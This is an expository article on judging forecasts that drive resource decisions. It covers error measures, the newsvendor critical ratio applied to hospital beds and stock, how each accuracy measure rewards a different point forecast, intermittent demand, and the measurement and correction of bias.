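# Judging forecasts used to allocate resources: bias, stability over time and calibration, as well as accuracy

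## From a forecast to a plan

Forecasting means estimating future quantities from present information. Hospitals forecast admissions, electricity companies forecast load and shops forecast sales, and all of them commit resources before they know the outcome. Forecast evaluation, which meteorologists call verification, compares forecasts with what later happened. It usually produces a single figure for accuracy, the typical size of the errors, but planners have reason to want more. Two forecasts with the same average error size can differ in bias, which is a persistent tendency to be too high or too low. Whether a forecast holds steady or changes every week until the date arrives also matters to anyone who has already hired staff based on it. When a forecaster attaches probabilities to outcomes, statisticians call those probabilities calibrated if they match how often the outcomes occur.

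### Forecasts, targets, budgets and plans

A forecast expresses a belief about what will happen, but many organisations also use the word for other kinds of number. *Choice under uncertainty*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, gives the example of a firm that forecasts demand of 100,000 units for a product. The firm may sensibly set its sales staff a target of 110,000 to motivate them. It may also plan to order 120,000 from the manufacturer, because demand could turn out higher and the firm would rather hold some unsold stock than run out. These numbers don't contradict one another, because only the 100,000 is a forecast. The target and the order are decisions, as is a budget, the money the firm sets aside.

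OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals* makes the same distinction and says that businesses often ignore it. Goals are what people would like to happen, and planning is finding actions that would make the forecast match the goal. It adds that managers too often set goals with no plan for reaching them and no forecast of whether they are realistic.

Suppose 105,000 units sell. Anyone can check that the forecast was 5,000 too low. The order was 15,000 above sales, but it may still have been right, given what the firm knew and what a stockout would have cost. An organisation that records only what it ordered, or how many beds it opened, therefore cannot find out later whether its forecaster was any good.

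### Dates and distributions

Every forecast has a forecast origin, the date it is made, and a target period, the day, week or year it is about. The time between them is the horizon. *Defining modeling tasks*, documentation for the "hubs" that collect forecasts of the same quantity from many teams, gives the target date as the origin date plus the horizon, counted in whatever unit the hub uses. A forecast made on 1 July 2022 of hospitalisations on 15 July has a horizon of two weeks.

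The horizon a planner needs depends on the decision. According to OTexts, managers schedule staff and transport from short-term forecasts, hire people and buy machinery from medium-term ones, and set strategy from long-term ones. So planners often forecast the same target period several times, from successive origins. A hospital might forecast the first week of January in June, when it can still recruit nurses, and again in December, when it can only rearrange the rota. The change from one forecast to the next is called a revision.

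The simplest forecast is a point forecast, which is a single number. The most complete is a predictive distribution, which gives probabilities for all possible outcomes. A planner can read quantiles from the distribution. The 0.8 quantile, for instance, is the value that the outcome has an 80% chance of not exceeding. Two quantiles form a prediction interval, so the interval from the 0.1 quantile to the 0.9 quantile has an 80% chance of containing the outcome.

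*Choice under uncertainty* shows how little a point forecast conveys on its own. In its example, the point forecast is 500 and past errors have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20. If errors follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, demand will be between 490 and 510 only 38% of the time, and the 95% interval runs from about 461 to 539. The normal distribution is a convenient assumption, but it fits badly where demand is small, since demand cannot fall below zero, and where people inside an organisation have reasons to push the forecast up or down.

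A decision about how many people to hire or how much to load into a container must be a single number, so managers often object that a range is no use to them. According to the chapter, this objection confuses the forecast with the decision. To choose a number from a distribution, managers also need to know the costs of being wrong in each direction.

### Measuring the error

Here $y_t$ is the outcome in period $t$ and $\hat{y}_t$ is its point forecast. The error is $e_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t$, so a positive error means that the forecast was too low. F4SG's *Forecast Quality* (2026), a set of teaching slides, uses this convention. *Error measures*, a textbook chapter, defines the error as forecast minus outcome, so anyone comparing reports of bias from different organisations should first check which convention each one uses.

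Over $n$ forecasts, the mean absolute error is the average size of the misses:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} |e_t|$$

The root mean squared error squares each miss before averaging and takes the square root at the end, which gives large misses extra weight:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t^2}$$

The mean absolute percentage error expresses each miss as a share of the outcome:

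$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \left|\frac{e_t}{y_t}\right|$$

Suppose a forecaster predicts 100 for each of three weeks and the outcomes are 90, 100 and 130. The errors are −10, 0 and 30, so the MAE is 13.3, the RMSE is 18.3 and the MAPE is 11.4%. MAPE is undefined if any outcome is zero, and F4SG advises people who use it to switch to another measure. RMSE favours forecasting the mean of the distribution, while MAE favours forecasting the median. All three measures discard the sign of the error, so none of them shows that the forecasts in this example were too low on average, with a mean error of +6.7.

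### How much to provide

Operations researchers have a standard model for getting from a distribution to a quantity, called the newsvendor problem. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newsvendor Inventory Problem*, a street seller must decide in the morning how many of the day's newspapers to buy, before knowing how many people will want one. The seller can order only once, and unsold papers are scrap by evening or go back to the wholesaler at a loss.

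The derivation proceeds one unit at a time. Let the shortage cost $c_{\text{short}}$ be the cost of having one unit too few, and the surplus cost $c_{\text{surplus}}$ the cost of having one too many. For the seller, the shortage cost is the profit lost on a sale, and the surplus cost is the wholesale price minus any refund from the wholesaler. Let $F(Q)$ be the probability that demand is at or below $Q$. Suppose the seller has already decided on $Q$ papers and is considering one more.

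The extra paper finds a buyer only if demand exceeds $Q$, which has probability $1 - F(Q)$. In that case it saves the shortage cost. Otherwise, with probability $F(Q)$, it is left over and the seller bears the surplus cost. The extra paper is worth buying as long as

$$c_{\text{short}} \times \bigl(1 - F(Q)\bigr) > c_{\text{surplus}} \times F(Q)$$

As $Q$ grows, the left side shrinks and the right side grows. The seller should stop where the two are equal, and rearranging that equality gives

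$$F(Q^*) = \frac{c_{\text{short}}}{c_{\text{short}} + c_{\text{surplus}}}$$

The fraction on the right is the critical ratio. The best quantity to provide is the quantile of demand at that ratio. When demand comes in whole units, this is the smallest quantity at which $F(Q)$ is at least the ratio.

The same MIT notes illustrate the rule with a gift shop that buys Christmas ornaments at 55 dollars, sells them at 80, and clears leftovers in January at 40. Ordering one ornament too few costs the shop 25 dollars of profit and ordering one too many costs 15, so the critical ratio is 25/(25 + 15), or 0.625. The shop puts the chances of selling 5, 6, 7 or 8 ornaments at 20%, 25%, 30% and 25%. The cumulative probability rises from 0.45 at six to 0.75 at seven, passing the critical ratio, so the shop should order seven. The expected profits confirm this, at 149 dollars for seven ornaments, 142 for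 six and 144 for eight.

When the two costs differ greatly, the best quantity is far from the point forecast. The baker in *Choice under uncertainty* makes bagels for 10 cents, sells them for 1.50 dollars and gives away any left over. The critical ratio is 1.40/1.50, about 93%. If demand has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 80, the baker should bake 618 bagels.

The same reasoning covers staffing, where surplus capacity means paying idle staff and a shortage means queues and lost customers. The planner has to estimate the shortage cost, which is usually harder to find than the surplus cost. The chapter cites research on a mail-order business in which the indirect costs of a stockout, through lost later sales, were almost twice the revenue lost on the missing item. In a public service, where the person who goes without has paid nothing and may suffer a good deal, the shortage cost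 is partly a judgement about how much weight to give to different people's harm.

### A district and its beds

For example, a health district might have to decide each week how many staffed beds to open. The number of beds needed is normally distributed with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. Each empty staffed bed costs the district 1 unit for the week, and each missing bed costs 4. The district cannot save an unused bed-week for later, so each week is a separate newsvendor problem.

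The critical ratio is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. For a normal distribution, a quantile is the mean plus $z$ standard deviations, where $z$ comes from a table or spreadsheet. At 0.8, $z$ is 0.842, so the district should open 100 + 0.842 × 20 beds, or about 117.

Rossi, in *The Newsvendor problem*, derives the expected cost of any provision $Q$ when demand is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. With $z = (Q-\mu)/\sigma$, and with $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ for the height of the standard bell curve and the area to the left of a point under it,

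$$C(Q) = (c_{\text{short}} + c_{\text{surplus}})\,\sigma\,\bigl[\varphi(z) - z\,(1 - \Phi(z))\bigr] + c_{\text{surplus}}\,(Q - \mu)$$

At the best provision the terms containing $z$ and $Q - \mu$ cancel, which leaves 5 × 20 × 0.28, or 28 units a week. Rossi's own numerical example has the same two costs with a standard deviation of 2, and its minimum is 2.8, a tenth as much. The cost of doing as well as possible is proportional to the spread. The formula also gives the cost of doing something else:

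| Beds opened | Chance of running short | Average empty beds | Average missing beds | Expected weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 69% | 4.0 | 14.0 | 59.8 |
| 100 | 50% | 8.0 | 8.0 | 39.9 |
| 110 | 31% | 14.0 | 4.0 | 29.8 |
| 117 | 20% | 19.2 | 2.2 | 28.0 |
| 130 | 7% | 30.6 | 0.6 | 32.9 |
| 140 | 2% | 40.2 | 0.2 | 40.8 |

A district that opens as many beds as the point forecast has a cost of 40 units a week, over two-fifths more than the minimum of 28 units, which it would reach by opening 117 beds. Opening 140 beds costs about the same as following the point forecast. The cost changes little near the minimum. Opening 110 beds costs only 6% more than opening 117, so small errors in the district's cost estimates matter little. The minimum of 28 units results from uncertainty about next week's need. If a forecaster could halve the standard deviation to 10, the district could open about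 108 beds and its cost would fall to 14 units.

### What makes a forecast good

The forecaster could fail the district in several ways. The meteorologist Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three things people mean when they call a forecast good. Consistency is the match between the forecast and what the forecaster believes. Quality is the match between forecasts and outcomes. Value is the benefit decision makers gain from using the forecast.

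A forecast is consistent if it matches what the forecaster believes, and an inconsistent one can raise the expected cost of a plan. Say a forecaster believes in a mean of 100 beds but reports 117 as the expected need because shortages are expensive. The planner adds the usual 17 for the same reason and opens 134 beds. The expected cost rises from 28 to about 36, though both people acted prudently and the forecaster's belief was right. Forecasts can also be inconsistent because they leave out uncertainty, which Murphy, quoted by Brown in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, calls "an extreme form of inconsistency". A forecaster who reports 100 without the standard deviation of 20 gives the planner no way to arrive at 117. Outsiders can rarely detect either kind of inconsistency because, as *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (2022) points out, the belief is recorded only in the forecaster's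 mind.

Forecast quality can be measured, but it has many aspects. *Forecast verification*, a reference website by meteorologists, lists nine attributes that Murphy distinguished, including bias, accuracy, sharpness and reliability, which is close to what other fields call calibration. According to the site, evaluators have traditionally emphasised accuracy and skill (accuracy relative to a simple reference forecast), although the other attributes also strongly influence a forecast's value.

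A forecast's value can differ sharply from its quality. The website's example of a high-quality forecast with little value is one of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. In the opposite case, a weather model predicts isolated thunderstorms in a region and they occur, but not where the model placed them. That forecast would score poorly on most standard measures, yet it could be very useful to someone drafting a public warning. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020), which applies Murphy's scheme to epidemics, adds that a forecast's value also depends on how forecasters communicate it.

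Murphy reported that the relation between a forecast's quality and its value is nonlinear, and that value may even fall as measured quality rises when the measure captures only one aspect of quality. In stock control, for example, the most accurate forecasting method does not always give the lowest inventory costs, as Goltsos, Syntetos and colleagues (2022) note in *Inventory*. They reviewed research on forecasting and stock control and found that researchers in the two fields had mostly worked separately, with forecasters treating a smaller error as an end in itself.

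Under the newsvendor rule, a district with a critical ratio of 0.8 depends on the forecaster's 0.8 quantile. A neighbouring district, where one bed too many is as bad as one too few, has a ratio of 0.5 and depends on the median. One forecaster may be excellent at the median but poor at the 0.8 quantile, while another has the opposite strengths. The two districts should then hire different forecasters, and no single accuracy figure could identify the right one for both.

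## What average error rewards, and when it misleads planners

An organisation that ranks forecasters by average error must first choose an error measure, and that choice determines which number a forecaster should report. Suppose a clinic will need 50, 100 or 200 appointments next week, each with a probability of one third. A forecaster who knows this should report 117, the mean, to minimise mean squared error; 100, the median, to minimise mean absolute error; and 50, the smallest outcome, to minimise mean absolute percentage error. Kolassa (2020) argued in *Why the "best" point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* that the best point forecast can't be identified until the measure is chosen.

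### The number each measure favours

Under absolute error, the best forecast is the median. This follows from the newsvendor rule, because absolute error treats a unit too few and a unit too many as equally bad, which corresponds to a critical ratio of 0.5.

For squared error, let $Y$ be the uncertain outcome and $x$ the forecast. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-x)^2\bigr] = \operatorname{Var}(Y) + \bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y]-x\bigr)^2$$

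The forecaster can do nothing about the variance of the outcome, and the second part disappears only when $x$ is the mean.

With percentage error, a miss of 50 counts as 100% if demand turns out to be 50, but as 25% if demand is 200, so low outcomes dominate the average. The forecast with the lowest expected percentage error is the median after dividing each outcome's probability by the outcome itself and rescaling the results to sum to one. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, calls this the (−1)-median. For the clinic, the rescaled probabilities are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and the median is 50 because more than half the weight falls there.

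The three numbers differ most when demand is skewed, with many low values and a few high ones. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) calculates them for a site whose demand averages 2 and follows a gamma distribution, which starts at zero and has a long right tail. It then adds a second, independent site with the same distribution. The chances in the third column follow from this distribution.

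| Error measure | Best forecast for one site | Chance that demand is higher | Sum of the two sites' forecasts | Best forecast of total demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 2.00 | 41% | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Absolute | 1.68 | 50% | 3.36 | 3.67 |
| Absolute percentage | 0.69 | 85% | 1.39 | 2.67 |

A planner with the bed district's costs needs the 0.8 quantile, which is about 3.0 here, but none of the three measures would lead a forecaster to report it. The last two columns matter to anyone who allocates from a central budget, because means add up across sites, while medians of skewed distributions and (−1)-medians generally do not. A manager who adds up site forecasts that aim at low percentage error gets 1.39, about a third of the average total need.

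Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset value, whose long-run average is 1, to test how far an error measure that doesn't suit the type of forecast can distort a comparison. A "statistician" knew the process generating the data and forecast its true mean each day. A "pessimist" forecast 0.05 every day. The statistician won on squared error, 5.07 to 7.61, but the pessimist won narrowly on absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and had about one eighteenth of the statistician's percentage error. When the statistician used the same knowledge to report the median instead of the mean, the absolute error fell to 0.86. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018) describes a similar result in disease forecasting, where a naive method beat a statistical model on both absolute and percentage error.

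Many businesses are exposed to this problem because they judge forecasts by percentage error. In the three most recent surveys of organisations that Gneiting collected, published between 1995 and 2007, 44% to 52% of respondents used absolute percentage error and no more than 10% used squared error. Gneiting recommends telling forecasters in advance which measure will apply. Alternatively, the organisation can ask for a particular number, such as the mean or a given quantile, and score it with a measure for which that number is the best answer.

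### A part needed three weeks in ten

Spare parts are an extreme case because demand for them is often intermittent, meaning that in most weeks nobody needs one. Suppose a workshop needs one unit of a part in three weeks out of ten, and nobody can predict which weeks. One forecaster predicts 0 every week, another predicts 0.3, which is the true average, and a third predicts 1.

| Weekly forecast | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | Percentage error, leaving out weeks without demand |
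|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 70% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0% |

A different forecast scores best on each measure. The forecast of zero has the lowest absolute error because it is exactly right seven weeks in ten, while 0.3 is never exactly right. The last column is included because percentage error is undefined when demand is zero. *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues, 2013) reports that many commercial packages handle this by dropping those periods. A forecast of 1 then appears perfect, as it would for a part needed once in a hundred weeks.

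Now suppose that keeping an unneeded part on the shelf costs the workshop 1 a week and lacking a needed one costs 4. The critical ratio is 0.8. The probability of zero demand is 0.7, which is below 0.8, so the workshop should hold one part, at an average cost of 0.7 a week. If it followed the forecast with the lowest absolute error, it would stock nothing and pay an average of 1.2 a week.

The same thing happens with real records. Teunter and Duncan (2006), in *Forecasting intermittent demand*, studied 5,000 spare parts of the UK Royal Air Force, with about one demand a year on average. They compared several methods, including Croston's, the standard one for intermittent demand, which divides the average size of past demands by the average gap between them, giving recent ones more weight. A benchmark that forecast zero every month had the lowest error per month. Teunter and Duncan then used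 each method's forecasts to set stock levels and compared the service achieved with the service intended. The zero forecast did worst on this test, while Croston's method and its variants came closest to the intended service.

Squared error is a better choice for such series, as *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) recommends, because the forecast that minimises it is the mean, which is above zero if the part is ever needed. Prestwich and colleagues simulated demand that occurred in one period out of five. The zero forecast had a lower absolute error than Croston's method (0.20 against 0.32) but a higher squared error (0.20 against 0.16). When they simulated demands that came in streaks, squared error became unreliable too. A weakness of their test is that it assumes Croston's method should rank above a zero forecast. Teunter and Duncan also found that squared error could favour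 the zero forecast, though less strongly than absolute error. The formula for squared error suggests that this happens because an estimate of the mean from only a few past demands can easily be further from the true mean than zero is.

*The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes how the competition's organisers dealt with the same difficulty. Entrants forecast 42,840 series of daily unit sales at Walmart, many of them mostly zeros, so the organisers chose an accuracy measure that rewards forecasting the mean.

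### Forecasts in a simulated stockroom

Neither squared error nor absolute error may closely track a planner's costs. Researchers test this in simulations by feeding each method's forecasts into a rule for ordering stock, running the rule against a record of demand, and adding up the costs of holding stock and running out.

In *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs*, Fukuhara, Alabdallah and colleagues (2026) generated three years of daily demand for truck parts under 48 scenarios, which varied the number of trucks per dealer, how long parts lasted and whether fleets grew. They trained seven methods on the first two years and used them to forecast the third.

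| Method | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error | Total cost (hundred thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.43 | 0.60 | 8.2 |
| Random forest | 0.43 | 0.59 | 7.5 |
| Support vector regression | 0.50 | 0.64 | 8.4 |
| SBA (Croston variant) | 0.51 | 0.66 | 7.8 |
| Croston's method | 0.52 | 0.67 | 7.4 |
| ARIMA | 0.53 | 0.68 | 7.5 |
| TSB (Croston variant) | 0.57 | 0.73 | 7.8 |

The first three are machine-learning methods and the others are statistical. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, tied for the lowest absolute error but cost 11% more than Croston's method, whose error was a fifth larger. Fukuhara and colleagues also correlated error with cost across the methods within each scenario. If accuracy saved money, the correlations would be strongly positive. They averaged −0.16 for absolute error and −0.06 for root mean squared error, so lower error was associated, if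 at all, with slightly higher cost.

Part of this may come from the set-up. Fukuhara and colleagues tuned every method to minimise absolute error, which pulls forecasts of intermittent demand towards zero, and then put the forecasts into ordering formulas that assume demand follows a bell curve. The set-up can't be the whole explanation, because random forest, which is also built from decision trees, had the same tuning and absolute error as XGBoost but cost 9% less. The study's four error measures do not include bias, so the cause of the gap remains unknown. The methods also had very little skill, with even the best explaining only about 2% of the variation in demand. Because every part had the same price and delivery time, the study cannot show what happens in a store where some parts cost a thousand times more than others.

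Average error fares better when demand is smoother. *The inventory performance of forecasting methods* (Petropoulos, Wang and Disney, 2019) tested eleven methods on 334 monthly industrial series from the M3 competition, a predecessor of M5. The study simulated an order-up-to policy, in which a firm orders enough each month to cover forecast demand until delivery, plus a safety stock proportional to the spread of its past forecast errors. It scored each method on a combination of holding cost, service level and fluctuation in orders.

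The accuracy and inventory rankings were fairly close, with a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 would mean identical order. The best method for inventory, which combines forecasts made from monthly, two-monthly and longer totals, ranked second on accuracy. The same three methods ranked lowest on both. The biggest difference was for a procedure that automatically selects an exponential smoothing model (a weighted average of the past in which older values count for less). It ranked third on accuracy and seventh on inventory, but the drop may mean little because it was one of seven methods in the middle of the inventory ranking that were statistically indistinguishable. Low bias was a worse guide to inventory performance than accuracy was. The naive method, which repeats the latest value, had the least bias of the eleven methods and the worst inventory score.

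Two features of this experiment favour accuracy. The safety stock formula turns larger errors directly into more stock, which builds in some link between error and cost. The series are also industry-level monthly figures, which are much steadier than one product's sales in one shop.

### Unequal costs

A third simulation makes it possible to see exactly where accuracy and cost part company. Marik, Saha and Chatterjee (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used seven methods to forecast daily food sales in the M5 data and ordered exactly the point forecast each day. Under that rule every unit of error is either a surplus or a shortage, so the average surplus and the average shortage add up to the mean absolute error. The average cost is therefore

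$$\text{cost} = c_{\text{surplus}} \times \text{MAE} + (c_{\text{short}} - c_{\text{surplus}}) \times \text{average shortage}$$

When a unit of shortage costs the same as a unit of surplus, only the size of the errors affects the total cost, so absolute error measures it exactly. As shortages become more expensive relative to surpluses, the direction of the errors matters more.

The two best methods in the study, both neural networks, show that the method with the lower average error is not always cheaper. The LSTM had an absolute error of 1.243 units, against 1.293 for the temporal CNN. The published costs imply that the LSTM was short by an average of 0.615 units a day and the CNN by 0.595. When a missing unit cost twice as much as a surplus one, the LSTM was cheaper, at 1.86 a day against 1.89, but the CNN was cheaper when a missing unit cost five or ten times as much. By the formula,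 the two methods cost the same at a ratio of about 3.5.

Otherwise, the seven methods ranked nearly the same on accuracy and cost at every ratio, and the naive method was always last. A shop could have chosen either neural network on accuracy alone and lost at most 2% compared with choosing the other. However, no retailer with expensive shortages would use the study's rule for ordering stock, which includes no safety stock and left the simulated shops meeting only 53% to 63% of demand.

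In *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance*, Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2025) applied a more realistic rule to the M5 data, using quantile forecasts and several versions of the order-up-to policy. They found that accuracy matters more when holding stock costs about as much as losing sales, or more. When lost sales cost more, the preferable method may not be the most accurate one, especially for products that sell intermittently and when the shop reorders often and receives deliveries quickly.

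The newsvendor rule explains why accuracy matters when holding stock and running out cost about the same, since the critical ratio is then near 0.5 and the planner needs a forecast close to the median. The rule does not by itself explain why accuracy should matter as much when holding stock costs more than running out. The finding about fast deliveries probably reflects how demand adds up over time. A shop that waits a month for stock has to forecast a month's total, and totals over many days tend towards a bell curve even when demand is zero on most days. With quick deliveries, the forecast covers only a few days, so the distribution of demand remains skewed.

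In hospitals, emergency services and power systems, a shortage usually does more harm than a surplus. Theodorou and colleagues found accuracy to be a less reliable measure in that situation, but their evidence comes from a retailer, which can keep most unsold stock to sell later.

### When average error is a fair guide

There is a good theoretical case for judging forecasts by accuracy. In the bed example, the lowest achievable cost was proportional to the standard deviation of demand. It is likewise proportional to the standard deviation of forecast errors if those errors follow a bell curve centred on zero and the planner knows their standard deviation and adds the right margin to each forecast. Every planner then has lower costs with the forecaster whose errors have the smaller standard deviation, however unequal the costs of providing too much and too little. For such errors, the root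 mean squared error equals the standard deviation and the mean absolute error is about 0.8 times as large, so both measures rank forecasters correctly. Petropoulos and colleagues give a similar cost formula and note that their data did not meet its assumptions, but the rankings by accuracy and by cost still largely agreed.

Average error is a reasonable guide when demand is high and steady enough for errors to be roughly symmetrical, the errors are centred on zero, and the planner sets the margin from their actual spread. It is also reasonable when the planner provides exactly the forecast amount and providing too much costs about the same as providing too little. Planners can trust large differences in accuracy more than small ones, because a method that is much worse on average, like the naive method in these simulations, tends to be expensive as well. This guidance does not cover intermittent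 demand, where a planner should check the method with the lowest average error against a forecast of zero.

Average error also has a practical defence. Fildes and Makridakis (1988), in *Forecasting and loss functions*, argued that one forecast often has many users, so fitting a method to each user's costs is impractical, and that there was little evidence that doing so would change which methods performed best. The first argument still holds for a national statistics office or a weather service, but the spare-parts results have weakened the second. Koutsandreas and colleagues (2022), in *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, ran a large comparison and found only small differences between the rankings that different error measures produce. This is reassuring for someone choosing between two accuracy measures, but several measures could agree with one another and all fail to reflect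 a planner's costs.

Planners who know their costs can score forecasts directly on those costs, as the VN2 inventory competition did, according to *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (2026). Another option is to blend forecasts for accuracy and stock costs together. *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* (2026) reports that this gave better results on Walmart and Royal Air Force data than optimising for either one. Any such result depends on the ordering rule used, and the method that is cheapest under one rule may not be cheapest under another.

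Improving the ordering rule may also save more than improving the forecast. Theodorou and Spiliotis (2023), in *Better Forecasts or More Appropriate Stock Control Policies?*, found that on the M5 data more accurate forecasts generally lowered inventory costs, but a better stock policy could lower them further. In the Royal Air Force study, service at first fell short of its target under every method, including Croston's. Teunter and Duncan traced the shortfall to the stock calculation, which left out the demand that triggers an order at the start of each wait for delivery. Once they included that demand, service under Croston's method came much closer to its target.

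## Bias: errors that lean one way

Overall bias is the mean of a forecaster's errors over a whole record. If the mean is +8 beds, the forecasts were 8 beds too low on average. Conditional bias is a lean that appears only in some seasons or places, or at some levels of demand, and it can be large even when the overall mean is zero. Organisations produce biased forecasts for several reasons, some deliberate, but an evaluator measures the bias the same way whatever its cause.

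### Two parts of squared error

Root mean squared error mixes bias with random scatter. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, separated the two:

$$\text{MSE} = \bar{e}^{\,2} + s_e^2$$

Here $\bar{e}$ is the mean error and $s_e$ is the error spread, meaning the standard deviation of the errors around their own mean.

Suppose two forecasters predict a district's bed need every week. Forecaster A has no bias, and its errors have a standard deviation of 20 beds. Forecaster B's forecasts are 8 beds too low on average, and its errors have a standard deviation of 18. B's mean squared error is 64 + 324, or 388, and A's is 400, so B is slightly more accurate. The comparison changes when a planner adds up the weekly forecasts, for example to decide how many nurses to employ for a year. The figures below assume that each week's error is independent of the others.

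| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error, one week | 0 | 8 |
| Error spread, one week | 20 | 18 |
| Root mean squared error, one week | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| Mean error, 52-week total | 0 | 416 |
| Error spread, 52-week total | 144 | 130 |
| Root mean squared error, 52-week total | 144 | 436 |

When weekly forecasts are added up, random errors partly cancel and their spread grows only with the square root of the number of weeks, but a bias grows in proportion to the number of weeks. B is more accurate than A on single weeks, but A is already more accurate on two-week totals (an error of 28.3 against 30.1). Over a year, B's forecasts fall short by 416 bed-weeks on average, and the error in B's total is three times as large as in A's. The same happens when a region adds up forecasts for 52 districts in a single week, if the forecasts have the same bias and their other errors are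 independent.

A second reason to look at bias and spread separately is that planners can remove the bias. Adding 8 to each of B's forecasts lowers their root mean squared error to 18, clearly better than A's. Reducing the spread is harder because it takes better information or a better method. Mincer and Zarnowitz recommend this kind of correction for a forecaster who repeatedly underestimates, provided the forecaster's method and the process being forecast stay much the same. If the bias changes over time, last year's correction may make this year's forecasts worse.

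### What a lean costs the district

In the bed example, where a missing bed costs four times as much as an empty one, the best plan is 117 beds, at an expected cost of 28 a week. A forecaster who is wrong about the mean but right about the spread moves the plan by the amount of the bias:

| Forecast mean | Beds opened | Expected weekly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 too low | 97 | 45 |
| 10 too low | 107 | 32 |
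| Correct | 117 | 28 |
| 10 too high | 127 | 31 |
| 20 too high | 137 | 38 |

Bias toward the less costly error still raises costs, because the district has already added a margin against shortages. Costs also rise faster than the bias. Doubling a downward bias from 10 to 20 raises the added cost from 4 units a week to 17.

Suppose the errors of forecasters A and B follow a bell curve, and the district adds 0.842 times the forecaster's error spread to each forecast without noticing B's bias. The expected cost is then 28.0 a week with either forecaster. But B's forecasts leave the district short of 4.2 beds in an average week, against 2.2 with A's, and savings on empty beds make up the difference. A district that looked only at total cost would miss that nearly twice as many people were going without a bed. If the district notices the bias and adds 8 to B's forecasts, its expected cost with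 B falls to 25.2 a week, and B becomes the better forecaster to hire.

Conditional bias can do as much damage as constant bias without showing up in the overall mean error. If forecasts are 10 too low in the winter half of the year and 10 too high in the summer half, the mean error for the year is zero, but the cost averages 31.5 a week, an eighth more than it would with unbiased forecasts. If the bias varies between places instead, a region can forecast its total need correctly and still send too many staff to one district and too few to another.

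A test of overall bias is very easy to pass. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) gives the example of a supermarket that randomly shuffles good sales forecasts among thousands of items. The average forecast still matches average sales. It would also match if every item had the same forecast, equal to the shop's average sales per item.

### Measures of bias

The simplest measure is the mean error, in beds, megawatts or whatever the forecast is about. To compare sites of different sizes, an evaluator can divide the sum of the errors by the sum of the outcomes:

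$$\text{relative bias} = \frac{\sum_t e_t}{\sum_t y_t}$$

If need averages 100 beds, B's relative bias is 8%. Dividing the total error by the total need avoids the undefined or very large percentages that can arise from averaging weekly percentage errors when need is zero or very small in some weeks. When there are many sites, the evaluator should calculate each site's bias before combining them. Otherwise, forecasts that are always too high at one site can cancel forecasts that are always too low at another. Averaging the absolute values of the site biases prevents this, but part of that average will be due to chance, since even unbiased forecasts rarely have a mean error of exactly zero.

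Neither measure can detect forecasts that are too low when they are low and too high when they are high. Mincer and Zarnowitz dealt with this by fitting a straight line to outcomes and forecasts:

$$y_t = a + b\,\hat{y}_t + v_t$$

where $v_t$ is whatever the line leaves unexplained. For forecasts with no bias at any level, $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 1, and the usual test asks whether the data are compatible with both at once. For example, a forecaster predicts 60 beds for each small district and 140 for each large one, and actual need averages 68 and 132. With equal numbers of each, the mean error is zero. The line, however, has an intercept of 20 and a slope of 0.8. It also supplies the correction, since 20 + 0.8 × 60 is 68 and 20 + 0.8 × 140 is 132.

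The regression splits squared error into three parts:

$$\text{MSE} = \bar{e}^{\,2} + (1-b)^2 s_{\hat{y}}^2 + (1-r^2)\,s_y^2$$

Here $s_{\hat{y}}^2$ and $s_y^2$ are the variances of the forecasts and the outcomes, and $r$ is the correlation between them. The first part comes from the overall lean, the second comes from a slope other than 1, and the third is what remains after the best straight-line correction. In the two-size example, the forecasts have a variance of 1,600, so the second part is 0.04 × 1,600 = 64, the same amount that B's constant bias of 8 adds.

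Mincer and Zarnowitz applied this to forecasts that American business economists, banks and corporations made for 1953 to 1963. One group underestimated gross national product by an average of 10.8 billion dollars. Bias accounted for 39% of the mean squared error in that group's forecasts of national product and 76% in its forecasts of consumer spending. Another group had little bias on national product (5% of squared error), but 55% came from the slope, because its high forecasts were too high relative to its low ones. Most of the forecasts failed the joint test at the 10% level. Each series covered only ten or eleven years, so these percentages are rough. Still, a planner using the first group's consumption forecasts could have removed most of the squared error by adding a constant.

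A regression finds bias that varies with the size of the forecast, so it can miss bias that depends on the season if winter and summer forecasts are similar in size. Calculating the mean error separately for each season or place is a cruder check, but it finds this kind of bias.

### Noticing a bias in time

Organisations with thousands of products can't run a regression on each one every week, so their software often uses a tracking signal. This is the running sum of the errors divided by their mean absolute size:

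$$\text{tracking signal} = \frac{\sum_t e_t}{\text{MAE}}$$

For errors of −10, 0 and 30, the tracking signal is their sum, 20, divided by their mean absolute value, 13.3, which gives 1.5. *Big Data–Supply Chain Management Framework for Forecasting* (2023) repeats a common rule of thumb that a method is sound while the signal stays between −4 and +4.

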